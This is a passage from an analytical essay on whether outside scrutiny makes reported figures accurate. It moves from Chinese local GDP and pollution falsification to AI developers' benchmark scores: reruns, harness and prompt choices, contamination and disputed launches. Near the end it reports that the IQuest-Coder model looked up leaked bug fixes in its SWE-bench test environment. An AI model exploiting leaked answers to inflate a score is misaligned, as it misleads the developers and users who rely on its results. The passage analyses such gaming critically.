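If engagement followed a bell curve, about 39% of city-years would be below −0.28, but only about 0.5% would be below −2.59. So depending on the method, WeChat would have backfired in well over a third of cases or in almost none. The results for the number of posts are similarly unstable. In the revision's ordinary estimates, more posts go with more exaggeration when engagement is below −0.59 if the data include 2017, and below −1.42 if they do not.

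The increase at an engagement level of −1 is also statistically weak, and it almost disappears without 2017.

Wang and colleagues have two good replies: the analysis by four levels of engagement and the comparison with cities that had not yet joined. Neither assumes a straight-line relationship, and WeChat's effect changes direction in both. But both still use the ratio, which is sensitive to honest growth, and both include 2017.

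The pollution test doesn't settle the matter either, because the researchers looked only for an average effect. If WeChat seemed to make pollution figures more accurate in engaged cities and less accurate elsewhere, the interaction effect for GDP would probably reflect some general difference between the cities. If pollution figures didn't show this pattern, the scrutiny explanation would be much stronger. Wang and colleagues already have the data to check this.

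The evidence that engaged cities improved more is therefore fairly good, though it shows only an association. Disengaged cities may have been harmed, but the evidence for that is weak.

### Did the scrutiny have to be there already?

Most of the variation in engagement consists of lasting differences between cities. A city with lasting engagement has it before WeChat arrives, when it arrives and afterwards, so comparing it with a city that never had it cannot show which of those times mattered. The differences seem to fit the claim that scrutiny must already exist, but they cannot establish it.

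A more informative study would compare cities that became engaged before joining WeChat, cities that became engaged only afterwards, and similar cities that never did. If only the first group's figures improved, scrutiny would have to come first. Nobody has run such an experiment or found a natural equivalent. The revised study's graph of its main result even groups cities by their engagement in 2016, three years after the first city in Liaoning joined.

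Wang and colleagues can follow scrutiny over time only in Liaoning. Complaints about official data rose there after 2013, which suggests that publication can prompt new questions, but residents also had a financial grievance. Caixin's *Liaoning Government Admits False Growth Data from 2011-14* (2017) cites a city party chief who said the exaggeration cost taxpayers in his area an extra 1,000 yuan each a year.

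More complaints did not quickly produce honest figures. The falsification that the governor admitted continued through 2014. According to Caixin, official accounts say it came to light through inspectors sent from Beijing in 2014 and a National Audit Office document from 2016. Residents' complaints may have helped the inspectors, but there is no public evidence that they did.

Public pressure can get Chinese officials to act in other areas. *Social Media Engagement Increases Government Action, Decreases Pollution* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2022) found that when citizens took part in environmental governance through social media, regulators made more effort and pollution fell. But those regulators were acting on pollution, not correcting their own false statistics, which they would have had more reason to protect.

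The most defensible of the three readings is that scrutiny must accompany disclosure. WeChat was associated with a larger fall in apparent exaggeration where residents were more active at the time, which is roughly what we would expect on this reading if active residents also questioned official figures. Scrutiny may also have to exist before disclosure, but the study cannot separate this stricter claim from the weaker one. The evidence from Liaoning gives some support to the idea that disclosure creates scrutiny, but not to the idea that the new scrutiny made the figures more accurate.

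## What else has reduced false reporting in China?

Official accounts credit inspectors and auditors from Beijing, not residents, with exposing Liaoning's false figures. If superiors can correct local statistics on their own, an engaged public is only one of several ways to keep those statistics accurate. China has also tried central inspection teams, central calculation, automatic instruments, ratings by a non-governmental organisation (NGO) and complaints from citizens.

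Some researchers have judged these measures by accuracy, which is how close a reported figure is to the truth. Others have judged them by compliance, which is whether a government or firm does what a rule requires, such as publishing its pollution records or keeping its emissions below a limit. Better compliance is only indirect evidence about misreporting, because a city can publish every required record and still fill them with false numbers.

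### Inspectors on the central payroll

In May 2009 the NBS and other central authorities began a campaign against local leaders who falsified statistics, made others do it, or retaliated against people who exposed it. The authorities could also punish leaders who failed to notice serious distortion, which made it harder for leaders to blame a subordinate. Penalties ranged from a warning to dismissal.

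The county statistics bureaus were supposed to help detect fraud but, like the city bureaus, they depended on local leaders. About 40% of counties also had survey teams, which the NBS had set up in 2005 to collect data on prices, household incomes and grain output. The NBS appointed and paid the teams' members, and from 2009 they also checked the county's own statistics. They could report any fraud they found straight to the NBS.

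Nian compared counties that had teams with counties that did not, using data on 1,779 counties from 2005 to 2018:

reported growth(c,t) = α × light growth(c,t) + β × team(c) × after(t) + county effect(c) + year effect(t) + error(c,t)

Here c is the county and t is the year. Team is 1 if the county had a survey team, and after is 1 from 2009 onwards. β is the extra change in reported growth in counties with a team, for a given growth in night lights.

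With all the controls included, Nian estimated that the reform lowered reported GDP growth by 0.576 percentage points a year (standard error 0.161), about a twentieth of the 10.84% average. Over ten years, that would leave an average county's reported GDP about 5% lower than it would have been without the reform.

Most of the NBS's teams grew out of earlier ones from 1984. The NBS had chosen the counties for those earlier teams by picking a random starting point in each province's list and selecting counties at regular intervals. When Nian used the 1984 teams as an instrumental variable, the estimate was −0.487, with a standard error of 0.225. This estimate is less precise, but it is harder to attribute to the NBS putting teams in counties whose growth was going to slow anyway, because the random selection in 1984 could not have depended on which leaders would falsify GDP 25 years later.

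The teams had no visible effect on reported growth between 2005 and 2009, when they already worked in these counties but did not yet check the figures. Nian also finds the fall after 2009 when looking only at changes within a single leader's term. The same leaders began reporting lower growth, so the reform did not work simply by replacing dishonest leaders with honest ones.

Ten extra points of growth in night lights went with only 0.17 points of reported growth in this study, so β is almost the plain difference in reported growth between the two groups. Counties with teams could therefore have actually grown more slowly. Nian has some evidence against this. Light growth barely changed after 2009, firm registrations rose by about 4.6% relative to other counties (standard error 2.6), and lending to small firms increased.

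Nian's model offers a reason why business might have improved. As in Ni and Jiang's model, two leaders compete for one promotion through real effort and falsification, but here each has only so much capacity for both. Let g be what a point of reported growth is worth to a leader's career, d the chance that a survey team detects falsification, and λ the penalty for each false point. If superiors also subtract the false growth that the team finds, then

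value of a real point = g

value of a false point = (1 − d)g − dλ.

Suppose g is 10 and λ is 5. Without an inspection team, d is 0 and a point of growth is worth 10 to the leader, whether real or false. If a team raises d to 0.2, a false point is worth only 7, and the leader has a reason to put more effort into the real economy. For a more ambitious leader with a g of 20, a false point is still worth 15, or three-quarters of a real one, so inspection changes the choice less.

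The reform had less effect where the party secretary was younger and so had more to gain from promotion, as the model predicts. Ni and Jiang found that younger city leaders falsified less to begin with, which could also explain the smaller effect, because inspectors would have had less to remove. The effect was also smaller in provinces with weaker institutions, where leaders may have found it easier to interfere or collude with the teams.

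The threat did not spread to neighbouring counties either. Each additional neighbour with a team lowered a county's reported growth by only 0.010 points, with a standard error of 0.071.

So local GDP figures can become more accurate without help from residents. But the improvement was modest, and the frauds in Liaoning and Weihai happened after the reform began.

### Taking the calculation out of local hands

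The local bureau stays in charge of the figure even when inspectors check it. Direct online reporting by large firms was a more drastic remedy, meant to stop local officials from handling the figure at all.

In *How can governments mitigate statistical data manipulation?*, Zhang, Wang and Tang (2025) tested that reform with Benford's law. In many natural sets of numbers, about 30% begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9, but invented figures often depart from this pattern. Signs of manipulation in firms' data fell by about 15% of a standard deviation after the reform, mostly among private firms.

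Benford's law is a partial test of accuracy, because the pattern of first digits would hardly change if an official multiplied every firm's output by 1.1. Direct reporting didn't stop officials from telling firms what to send, as they did in Henglan.

The NBS next centralised the calculation of GDP itself. Local and national authorities had used different methods since 1985, but in early 2020 the NBS introduced a single set of standards and procedures. It also planned to revise the historical figures. According to Xinhua's *China to issue revised local GDP numbers under unified accounting* (2019), the NBS expected the provinces' combined GDP to be slightly below the national figure, because some government institutions' activities appear only in the national accounts. Choi (2019) reported in *China tries to quell doubts about growth figures with new measures* that the NBS acknowledged "shortcomings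 and problems" in the old system.

The reform was thus designed to turn the provinces' notorious surplus into a small shortfall. That makes the accounts consistent but does not prove them accurate, because if one agency calculates both the provincial and national totals by one method, they should agree even when firms' returns are false. Adding up the provinces' figures used to be the simplest outside check on local GDP, but it now reveals much less.

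### What officials falsified after the reform

Disciplinary cases from 2026 show that officials still interfere with the raw data. 中国军网's *3起整治形式主义为基层减负典型问题公开通报*, an official notice from July, describes fraud in parts of Zhangzhou and Nanping, two cities in Fujian province. In 2025 some local officials there handed down "guidance numbers" in envelopes, and some filled in firms' returns themselves. After Beijing had ordered a clean-up, the misreporting rate for large firms' industrial output in Zhangzhou's Changtai district was still 28.28% in the first five months of 2026. Officials told some half-idle firms that their output must not fall below the previous year's.

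After the NBS told the two cities that it had found fraud in three of their districts and counties, the cities still rated all three "excellent" in their annual assessments. Detecting fraud does not deter it if the assessors ignore the findings.

In November the authorities criticised Cangzhou, in Hebei province, for setting high targets without checking the results, according to Xinhua's *中央层面整治形式主义为基层减负专项工作机制办公室 中央纪委办公厅公开通报3起整治形式主义为基层减负典型问题* (2026). One of its counties needed investment from other provinces, so it asked local firms to take on token outside shareholders just before the assessment date. One shareholder paid 1,000 yuan for a stake of 0.02%. The county claimed 17 investment projects this way. Another county got online retailers to overstate their sales and fabricated payment records to support them. Inspectors checked five of these firms and found four had misreported, with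 sales off by more than threefold.

Officials also falsify figures that are not used to calculate GDP. Wei (2026) reported in *Just how far are China's local officials going* that the city of Nanning inflated its 2024 revenue by 2.83 billion yuan. It had state-owned companies pay for land they had received for free, then returned the money as compensation. One plot went through as many as 18 such transactions. A July 2026 *People's Daily* commentary mentions a district of Nanjing that "bought" export data from elsewhere to improve its ranking.

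These cases show that centralising the final calculation did not remove the motive to falsify the data used in it. We can't tell from them whether falsification has become more or less common since 2020, because the authorities chose which cases to publicise and were looking harder after making statistical fraud a priority in October 2025.

The government has mostly responded with more punishment. In December 2023 the Communist Party explicitly made statistical manipulation a breach of discipline, China Daily reported. In its plan for 2026 to 2030, the NBS promises to consolidate the unified accounting system and to act against false reporting, concealment and refusal to report, according to Xinhua.

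One new measure uses disclosure as a penalty. Since 1 December 2026, firms that seriously falsify statistics have been named on a public list for one to three years, up from one year, according to Xinhua. This may make firms more careful, but in Fujian and Hebei officials had told firms what to report. A firm under that pressure may still risk being listed rather than defy its county government.

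### Replacing officials with instruments

City officials also used to understate air pollution. According to the American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022), China began automating its monitoring stations in 2014 so that readings no longer depended on local staff.

Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, took advantage of cities automating their pollution monitoring on different days. They made 654 comparisons of reported pollution just before and just after a switch. This regression discontinuity design assumes that true pollution did not jump on the day of the switch. Reported levels of PM10, particles small enough to inhale, rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. If the new readings were right and the air had not changed, the old ones had been about 26% too low.

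Greenstone and colleagues found more underreporting in poorer cities and in more polluted ones, where there was more pollution to hide. Differences between the old and new equipment alone seem unlikely to produce a gap that varied with a city's income, though they could explain some of the jump.

Automated pollution monitoring is the clearest case of improved accuracy, and the public had no part in bringing it about. Online searches for face masks and air filters rose after automation improved the data, so residents had apparently been protecting themselves too little because they believed the old figures. They had not become suspicious enough of the false published data to correct it.

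Automation helps most where the figure is a direct physical measurement, such as an air monitor's reading. GDP can't be measured this way, because someone has to decide how to value a haircut or which city should count a factory's output.

### An outside group keeps score

Since May 2008, Chinese cities have had to publish information about how they manage pollution, including firms' violations and the handling of citizens' complaints. Many published little of it. The Institute of Public and Environmental Affairs (IPE), a Chinese NGO, rates cities from 0 to 100 on how well they follow these rules. A city earns 60 points for fully complying with the letter of the rules and the other 40 for making the information timely and easy to use.

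Anderson, Buntaine and colleagues worked with IPE to test whether the ratings changed anything (*Non-Governmental Monitoring of Local Governments Increases Compliance with Central Mandates*, 2019). They chose 50 cities that nobody had rated before, scored them all, and published the scores of 25 picked at random. The other 25 did not know they were being scored.

| Average score | Before | After one year | After two years |
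|---|---|---|---|
| Published cities | 39.9 | 48.8 | 53.4 |
| Unpublished cities | 39.8 | 41.5 | 46.3 |

The published cities gained about 7 points more than the others. The difference was significant in the first year (p < 0.01) and borderline in the second (p = 0.06). This difference probably understates the full effect, because a city also improved when IPE published the score of another city in its province.

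Anderson and colleagues found little sign of public pressure behind the cities' improvement. Residents of the published cities did not post more about pollution or transparency on Weibo, and posts containing some of the pollution keywords seem to have become rarer. Citizens' petitions may have increased slightly, but the evidence is weak. All 20 city officials they interviewed described directives from above, and none described significant public pressure. However, a city could have improved quickly enough to prevent complaints, which would make public pressure look weaker than it was.

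The researchers think that the ratings instead made checking cheaper for higher levels of government. Scoring one city took about a week of one person's work. In their model, the central government decides whether to check a city, and the city decides whether to break the rules. The two settle at the point where

chance that the city breaks the rules = cost of checking / what the centre recovers by catching it.

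Suppose a check costs the centre 2 and catching a violation recovers 10. Checking then breaks even when cities break the rules 20% of the time. If cities broke them more often, the centre would always check and they would stop. If they broke them less often, it would never check and they would start again. If an NGO halves the cost of checking, the rate falls to 10%. Harsher penalties do not change the rate, because the centre can then check less often and still deter cities just as much.

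The experiment did not find a larger effect in cities where residents posted more about pollution and transparency. But it covered only 50 cities and could easily have missed such a difference, so it does not contradict the WeChat study. Anderson and colleagues chose cities they expected to respond well, and regard their result as an upper limit for cities in general.

The ratings measured compliance. IPE gave high marks to lists of violations only if they named specific firms and dates. This makes vague disclosure less rewarding, but a detailed record can still be false or incomplete.

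The authorities also limited what NGOs could do. One local group using IPE's method told the researchers that the government had cancelled its plan to send thousands of volunteers to monitor rural drinking water. An NGO that helps Beijing supervise cities seems to have more freedom than one that mobilises residents.

### Complaints in public and in private

Citizens can also pressure regulators directly. In *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024) ran a national experiment on firms that violated pollution standards. They assigned some firms to public appeals, in which citizens complained to the regulator on social media, and others to private appeals.

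Public appeals substantially reduced violations and emissions, while private appeals had a smaller effect. The regulator learns about the violation either way, so the difference suggests that having a public audience mattered. Buntaine and colleagues think that public appeals made regulators worry less about economic growth and more about unrest.

The researchers randomly varied the share of firms that received appeals in each prefecture to test whether regulators with limited staff had just moved their attention from one polluter to another. Pollution from firms without appeals did not rise to offset the improvement.

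Publicity seems to have mattered more here than in the ratings experiment, possibly because an appeal names a firm and a violation and asks a particular office to act, while a city's transparency score gives residents nothing so specific to demand. The experiment measured firms' behavior and regulators' enforcement but did not test whether either group reported honestly.

### Disclosure by order

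In a 2017 pilot, the central government told selected counties and urban districts to publish much more about their work in 25 areas, including planning, budgets, health care and social services. *The impact of local government information disclosure on county-seat development* (Yan and Lyu, 2026) compares 62 of these pilot counties with other counties, using data on 1,366 counties from 2015 to 2022.

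They looked at how counties used land in their main towns. Beijing had criticised counties for expanding these towns without providing enough room for businesses or public services. The shares of land for both purposes were falling nationwide, but after the pilot they fell more slowly in the counties that took part.

Yan and Lyu then divided the counties by how many messages residents had left for local leaders on a national message board in 2018. The pilot had a statistically significant effect only in counties with more than seven messages. This resembles the WeChat result and appears to independently support the idea that disclosure needs an engaged public.

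The support is weaker than it looks. Yan and Lyu do not report a direct test of the difference between the two groups, and an effect can be significant in one group but not in the other even when the two effects are similar. They counted total messages rather than messages per resident, so the counties in the high group probably have larger populations. They also used the count from the year the pilot ended, and the extra information could have prompted some of the messages by then.

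During the pilot, provincial authorities also inspected the counties and made the work part of their performance assessments, and outside organisations evaluated the results. County leaders may therefore have been responding to the inspections rather than to residents. The study's outcome was land use, so it did not measure the accuracy of what counties published, and it measured their compliance with the disclosure rules only loosely.

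### Substitutes for local scrutiny and ways of creating it

Some of these measures replace scrutiny by residents, while others try to produce scrutiny where it was missing.

| Measure | Who does the checking | What researchers or officials could observe | Relation to local scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey teams (Nian) | Central inspectors | Accuracy, estimated | Substitute |
| Direct reporting (Zhang and colleagues) | The NBS, using firms' own returns | Accuracy, in part | Substitute |
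| Unified GDP accounting | The NBS | Consistency between totals | Substitute |
| Air monitors (Greenstone and colleagues) | Instruments | Accuracy | Substitute |
| City ratings (Anderson and colleagues) | An NGO, probably to the benefit of higher authorities | Compliance | Creates scrutiny, mostly not local |
| Citizen appeals (Buntaine and colleagues) | Citizens and regulators | Compliance | Creates scrutiny |
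| County disclosure pilot (Yan and Lyu) | Residents and provincial inspectors | Land use | May depend on existing engagement |

Figures can therefore become more accurate without an engaged local public. The survey teams and the air monitors improved accuracy because local leaders controlled neither. The teams also had access to the county's data, and AI developers' agreements with embedded assessors are meant to provide the same combination of independence and access.

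Scrutiny does not always have to exist before disclosure. The cities in the ratings experiment had been required to publish for about seven years before anyone rated them, and they complied better once they were rated. The survey teams were in place early but had no effect until they had the authority to check. In Fujian, the checkers had authority and found the fraud, but their findings did not affect the cities' assessments.

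The two experiments that created scrutiny both measured compliance, and the measures that clearly improved accuracy did not involve the public. The WeChat study is therefore the main evidence that public scrutiny makes local statistics more accurate, despite its measurement problems. A better test would copy the ratings experiment but score cities on whether their figures were plausible, and publish the scores for only half of the cities.

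## Are AI developers' scores accurate where anyone can rerun the test?

In China, the measures that clearly made figures more accurate relied on inspectors or instruments that local leaders did not control. An outsider who doubts an AI developer's score on a public benchmark can often rerun the test. If developers misreport less when outsiders can check, these scores should be among the developers' most accurate claims.

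### One science test, eight models

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, written so that the answers are hard to find with a web search. The test is simple to run. The tester gives the model an instruction, a question and four possible answers, then counts how often the model picks the right one.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, compared published GPQA Diamond scores with its own results. For each of eight developers, it used the best-performing model it had tested.

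| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Difference (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
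| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Epoch AI concludes that systematic overestimation is rare. It also looked for majority voting and found no evidence of it. In majority voting, a developer asks the model each question many times and counts only its most common answer, which would raise the published scores above Epoch AI's.

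The test is not very sensitive, though. A published score counts as significantly different only if it is at least about two standard errors from Epoch AI's, which is about four percentage points for Grok 4 and six for Claude Opus 4.1 or DeepSeek R1. Anthropic could have published 79% for Claude Opus 4.1, nearly six points above Epoch AI's result, and the difference would not have counted as significant.

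Pooling the models gives a sharper answer. Mistral has to come out, because it had not published a score and Epoch AI used a third party's figure that the company had endorsed. For the other seven,

average excess = (1.2 + 1.7 − 0.2 + 2.8 + 0.5 + 1.6 + 0.4) / 7 ≈ 1.1 points.

If the errors are independent, the standard error of this average is one-seventh of the square root of the sum of the seven squared standard errors, or about 1.0. The true average excess could plausibly be anywhere from −0.9 to 3.1 points. Six of the seven developers' scores are above Epoch AI's, which hints that developers' scores run slightly high. But if developers reported honestly, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would still occur about one time in eight.

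Epoch AI's standard errors may also be too large for this comparison. For a model that gets 73.2% of 198 questions right, luck in which questions the test contains produces a standard error of √(0.732 × 0.268 / 198), or about 3.1 points, which is nearly all of the 3.2 points in the table for Claude Opus 4.1. But the developer and Epoch AI used the same questions, so this luck affected both scores equally. If developers published their models' individual answers, comparing the two runs question by question would remove this source of error and could reveal smaller exaggerations.

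### A wider comparison finds a gap

SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), a project by the research fellow Sam Donahue, covers far more scores. Donahue found 194 cases, across 15 benchmarks, in which a developer and an independent evaluator had both tested the same model on the same benchmark. The developers' scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average (95% confidence interval 3.51 to 6.55).

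American and Chinese developers did not differ significantly. The project's main page gives a p-value of 0.29 for that comparison and *About This Project* (Donahue, 2026) gives 0.13, both well above the usual threshold of 0.05.

A gap of five points is hard to reconcile with the GPQA results unless the other benchmarks are different, which they probably are. A tester has few choices to make when running GPQA Diamond, but dozens when running a benchmark in which a model repairs software over many steps. One of the 194 pairs is a GPQA Diamond score for the model MiMo-V2-Flash, which its developer put at 83.7% and the testing firm Artificial Analysis at 83.5%. SPAR's *How We Built This* presents this pair as typical. It cannot be typical if the average gap is 5.0 points, but it does fit Epoch AI's results for the same benchmark.

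Donahue tried to exclude pairs that differed in method. Each pair had to match on model version, benchmark version and test set-up. Where nobody had documented the set-up, a language model judged whether it matched, which must often have been close to guesswork. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined 180 combinations of model and benchmark that both the developer and a third party had reported. It checked whether the reports gave basic settings that another tester would need, such as the maximum answer length and the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. The third parties' reports gave 16.6% of these settings on average, and the developers' reports gave none.

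So some of the five-point gap probably comes from developers and outsiders testing in different ways, not from false arithmetic. But developers are still misreporting if they regularly choose the method that gives the higher score and let readers assume they used an ordinary one.

Donahue's own audit lists 27 problems with the method behind this estimate, including a bias towards versions of models that reason at length and an arbitrary rule for excluding extreme gaps. The 194 pairs may also be unrepresentative, since outsiders choose which models to retest. But an outsider ran the test in all 194 cases, and there was still a gap on average.

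### Most scores never get a second run

Reuel and colleagues assembled results for 49,865 combinations of model and benchmark and found that 98.2% had results from only one party. That party was often an independent tester rather than the developer, so most of these results are not developers' unchecked claims. But there is no second party's result to compare them with.

In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported scores on the same measure, the scores differed by more than the researchers' threshold of 5%. The threshold does not account for chance, and the count does not show whose scores were higher, so this is evidence of inconsistency but not of exaggeration.

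Reporting by the developer alone was least common for safety benchmarks, at 0.8%, and most common for agentic benchmarks, at 15.1%. In an agentic benchmark, the model uses tools and takes many steps to complete a task, so the harness can affect the result in many ways. Outsiders are therefore least likely to have reported results for the type of benchmark where developers have the most freedom in how they run the test.

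*The novelty exposed* (2026) examined the technical reports of 40 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Only eight reports included any evaluation by a third party. Twenty-two copied some or all of the rival models' scores from other reports, so the scores in a single table might come from different test procedures. Only eight reran the rivals under a single set-up, as Mistral did for its 7B model.

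A rerun can also give an inaccurate score. Many testers pay a hosting company to run an open-weight model instead of installing it themselves. Epoch AI tried several hosts and found that some cut answers short or returned nothing. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on GPQA Diamond through the best hosts and below 40% through the worst. Epoch AI deliberately counted failed requests as wrong answers in that experiment, which it normally avoids, but a careless tester might not notice the failures.

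A model's score can depend on which host runs it, which weakens the threat that reruns pose to a dishonest developer. An outsider who gets 40% where the developer published 80% may only have picked a bad host. Hosts also tend to run new models worse than established ones, so reruns are least reliable just after a launch, when attention is highest.

### A model with two true scores

In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that its new model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions. A model must work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people.

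The figure was correct. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, had run its own tests of the model and reported the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. But it used two harnesses, and Astra's best score with the foundation's standard harness was 62.7%.

The standard harness gives every company's model the same plain interface. Between moves, the model keeps only the notes it wrote. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the provider adapter, uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the game's history when it grows too long. The difference in scores was largest at the "low" reasoning effort setting, where Astra scored 17.5% with the standard harness and 98.0% with the adapter.

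OpenAI had already argued that the standard harness was unfair to its models. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), by OpenAI researchers Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders, reports that the harness discarded the reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move, so the model had to work out each game afresh. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the record raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI trains its models to work with these features and uses them in its products, so the higher score is arguably more realistic for a customer.

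ARC Prize argues that the standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies. Both arguments are reasonable, but they answer different questions. Comparing one company's adapter score with another's standard score is misleading. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that by December a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100% with an adapter and 70.3% without, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard ranking with 81.2%. Comparing 100% with 81.2% would put OpenAI's model about 19 points ahead, although it is about 11 points behind when both models use the standard harness.

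Independent testing did not prevent this, because OpenAI could choose which of ARC Prize's two results to put in its announcement. ARC Prize now lists and labels both on its leaderboard. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI does disclose in its launch post that its scores are the maximum at any level of reasoning effort. It also describes how the company revised several of the post's figures after publishing it.

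ARC-AGI-3 is an extreme case, but the harness also affects scores on ordinary benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix bugs in real software, Epoch AI found that changing the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15. Both shifts are more than twice the average gap in Donahue's data, so differences in harness could produce that gap even if no developer invented results.

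### Choosing the best wording

Developers can also choose the prompt, the text that tells the model what to do. The effect of this choice is clearest in research on embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that a computer can find texts with similar meanings. The usual benchmark for these models lets the developer supply its own instruction for each task and records one score.

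*One prompt is not enough* (Kostiuk and Enevoldsen, 2026) tested six embedding models on 11 datasets, using about 40 sensible instructions for each. Most models' published scores were above their median score across the wordings. For a typical combination of model and task, the standard deviation across wordings was 2% to 6% of the average score, though in a few cases it reached 30% to 45%.

A developer that can choose which prompt to use can raise its reported score even if scores vary only modestly between prompts. Suppose a model averages 60 points and its score varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, or 4% of the average. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of five prompts will score about 2.8 points above the average, and the best of 40 about 5.2 points above it. A developer could therefore gain five points by trying 40 prompts and reporting the best score,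 without changing the model, and anyone who reran the test with the same prompt would confirm the result.

Prompt choice can also change the ranking. When Kostiuk and Enevoldsen gave bge-large its best prompts and left the other models with their defaults, it rose from fifth place to third. When they also gave the rivals their worst prompts, they could put any of the six models first, including the one that normally came last. No developer controls its rivals' entries on a public leaderboard, so the second result is an upper limit on what a developer could gain there. A developer could come closer to that limit in its own launch chart, where it may choose the settings for every model.

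This can happen without bad intentions, because a developer tries several prompts while building the model and naturally reports the score from the one that worked. Some of the published scores were also too low because the default prompt suited the model badly. These were small models, and Epoch AI found that the prompt had a much weaker effect on a large reasoning model. That model's average score on GPQA Diamond ranged from 74% to 80% with different prompts and temperatures, but repeated runs with the same settings varied about as much.

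### Choosing the test

Developers also choose which results to show. Baack and colleagues found that 38.5% of the benchmarks in their study appeared in only one model's announcement. The benchmark highlighted most often, the mathematics test AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. A customer choosing between two models may find few tests with published scores for both.

Developers also write some of the tests. In 2025 they highlighted 36 benchmarks that they had fully or partly created, and OpenAI was responsible for ten of them. More than half of the 36 dated from that year. A company that designs a test decides which abilities it measures, although there are also innocent reasons for developers to write their own, since models outgrow old tests and developers know where those tests fall short.

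AI developers can describe the same test differently. The LiveCodeBench paper presents the benchmark as a test of programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that cited the benchmark described it that way. Others presented it as evidence of reasoning or of skill at agentic tasks.

Sometimes developers leave out part of a test. OpenAI disclosed that it ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models. Infrastructure problems caused the omission, which makes the scores slightly uncertain. A model that solves 70% of the 477 problems would score between 66.8% and 71.4% on all 500, depending on how it did on the other 23.

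The most serious weakness of a rerun is that it cannot show whether the model had already seen the answers. If a benchmark's questions were in the training data, the developer and the outsider will get the same inflated score. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* says the company stopped publishing results on that test because scores increasingly reflected how much of it a model had seen in training. Neither Donahue's comparison nor Epoch AI's can detect this problem. Matching scores show that the developer scored the test correctly, but the model may still be less capable than its score suggests.

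OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, then audited that test too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Although OpenAI had recommended the test, it also had something to gain from discrediting it, because Anthropic's lead on it was part of PitchBook's case for Anthropic's competitive advantage.

Developers do not necessarily stop using a test when its flaws are exposed. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a popular benchmark, had official answers that conflicted with published research. According to Baack and colleagues, more than 60% of the references to the benchmark in that year's release announcements came after the report.

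### Three scores that outsiders challenged

In April 2025 Meta announced that its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, had performed very well on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The website had tested an experimental version tuned for conversation, as Meta's announcement mentioned, not the version that people could download. Users who tried the public version noticed the difference. The experimental version had ranked second, but when the website tested the public one, it ranked around 32nd.

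Meta denied that it had artificially boosted Llama 4's scores. Forlini reports that Yann LeCun, who had been Meta's chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the benchmark results. His remark is informed, but it is not quite an admission by Meta, because he had left the company and had not led the Llama 4 team.

Epoch AI's comparison also includes Llama 4 Maverick, whose published score was 2.8 points too high. That is the largest excess of the eight, but only one standard error. Meta's score was thus roughly right on a test that anyone could repeat with the public model. Its Chatbot Arena result, however, was for a version that nobody could download, and was misleading about what users would get.

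OpenAI's o3 had a similar problem. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems. After the model's release in April 2025, Epoch AI, which had created the benchmark, measured about 10%. Epoch AI said OpenAI might have used more computing power, a better harness or a different selection of problems. OpenAI's December results had also included a lower figure close to Epoch AI's, but the higher one got the attention. An OpenAI researcher said the company had optimised the released version for speed and everyday use. OpenAI explained the gap and did not withdraw the original figure, so that figure is better described as a score for a different system than as an error.

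Most of FrontierMath's problems are secret, so an ordinary customer could not have made this discovery. Epoch AI could because it already held the questions. The Decoder notes that OpenAI had funded the benchmark without the public knowing, but Epoch AI still published the unflattering result.

IQuest-Coder's developer published an inflated score by mistake. The Chinese programming model is fairly small, with 40 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), yet in its developer's tests it beat much larger rivals on SWE-bench Verified. Each task in that test gives the model a copy of some software from before programmers fixed a bug. An outside developer known as Xeophon found that IQuest's test environment also contained the software's later history, including the fixes, and that the model had looked some of them up. IQuest repeated the test without the leak and lowered its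 published score from 81.4% to 76.2%.

In this case scrutiny worked as its advocates hope. The materials were public, an outsider examined them without asking for permission, and the developer corrected the number. But the correction came after the first few days of excitement, and honest developers also make this kind of error.

### Deterred, or simply honest?

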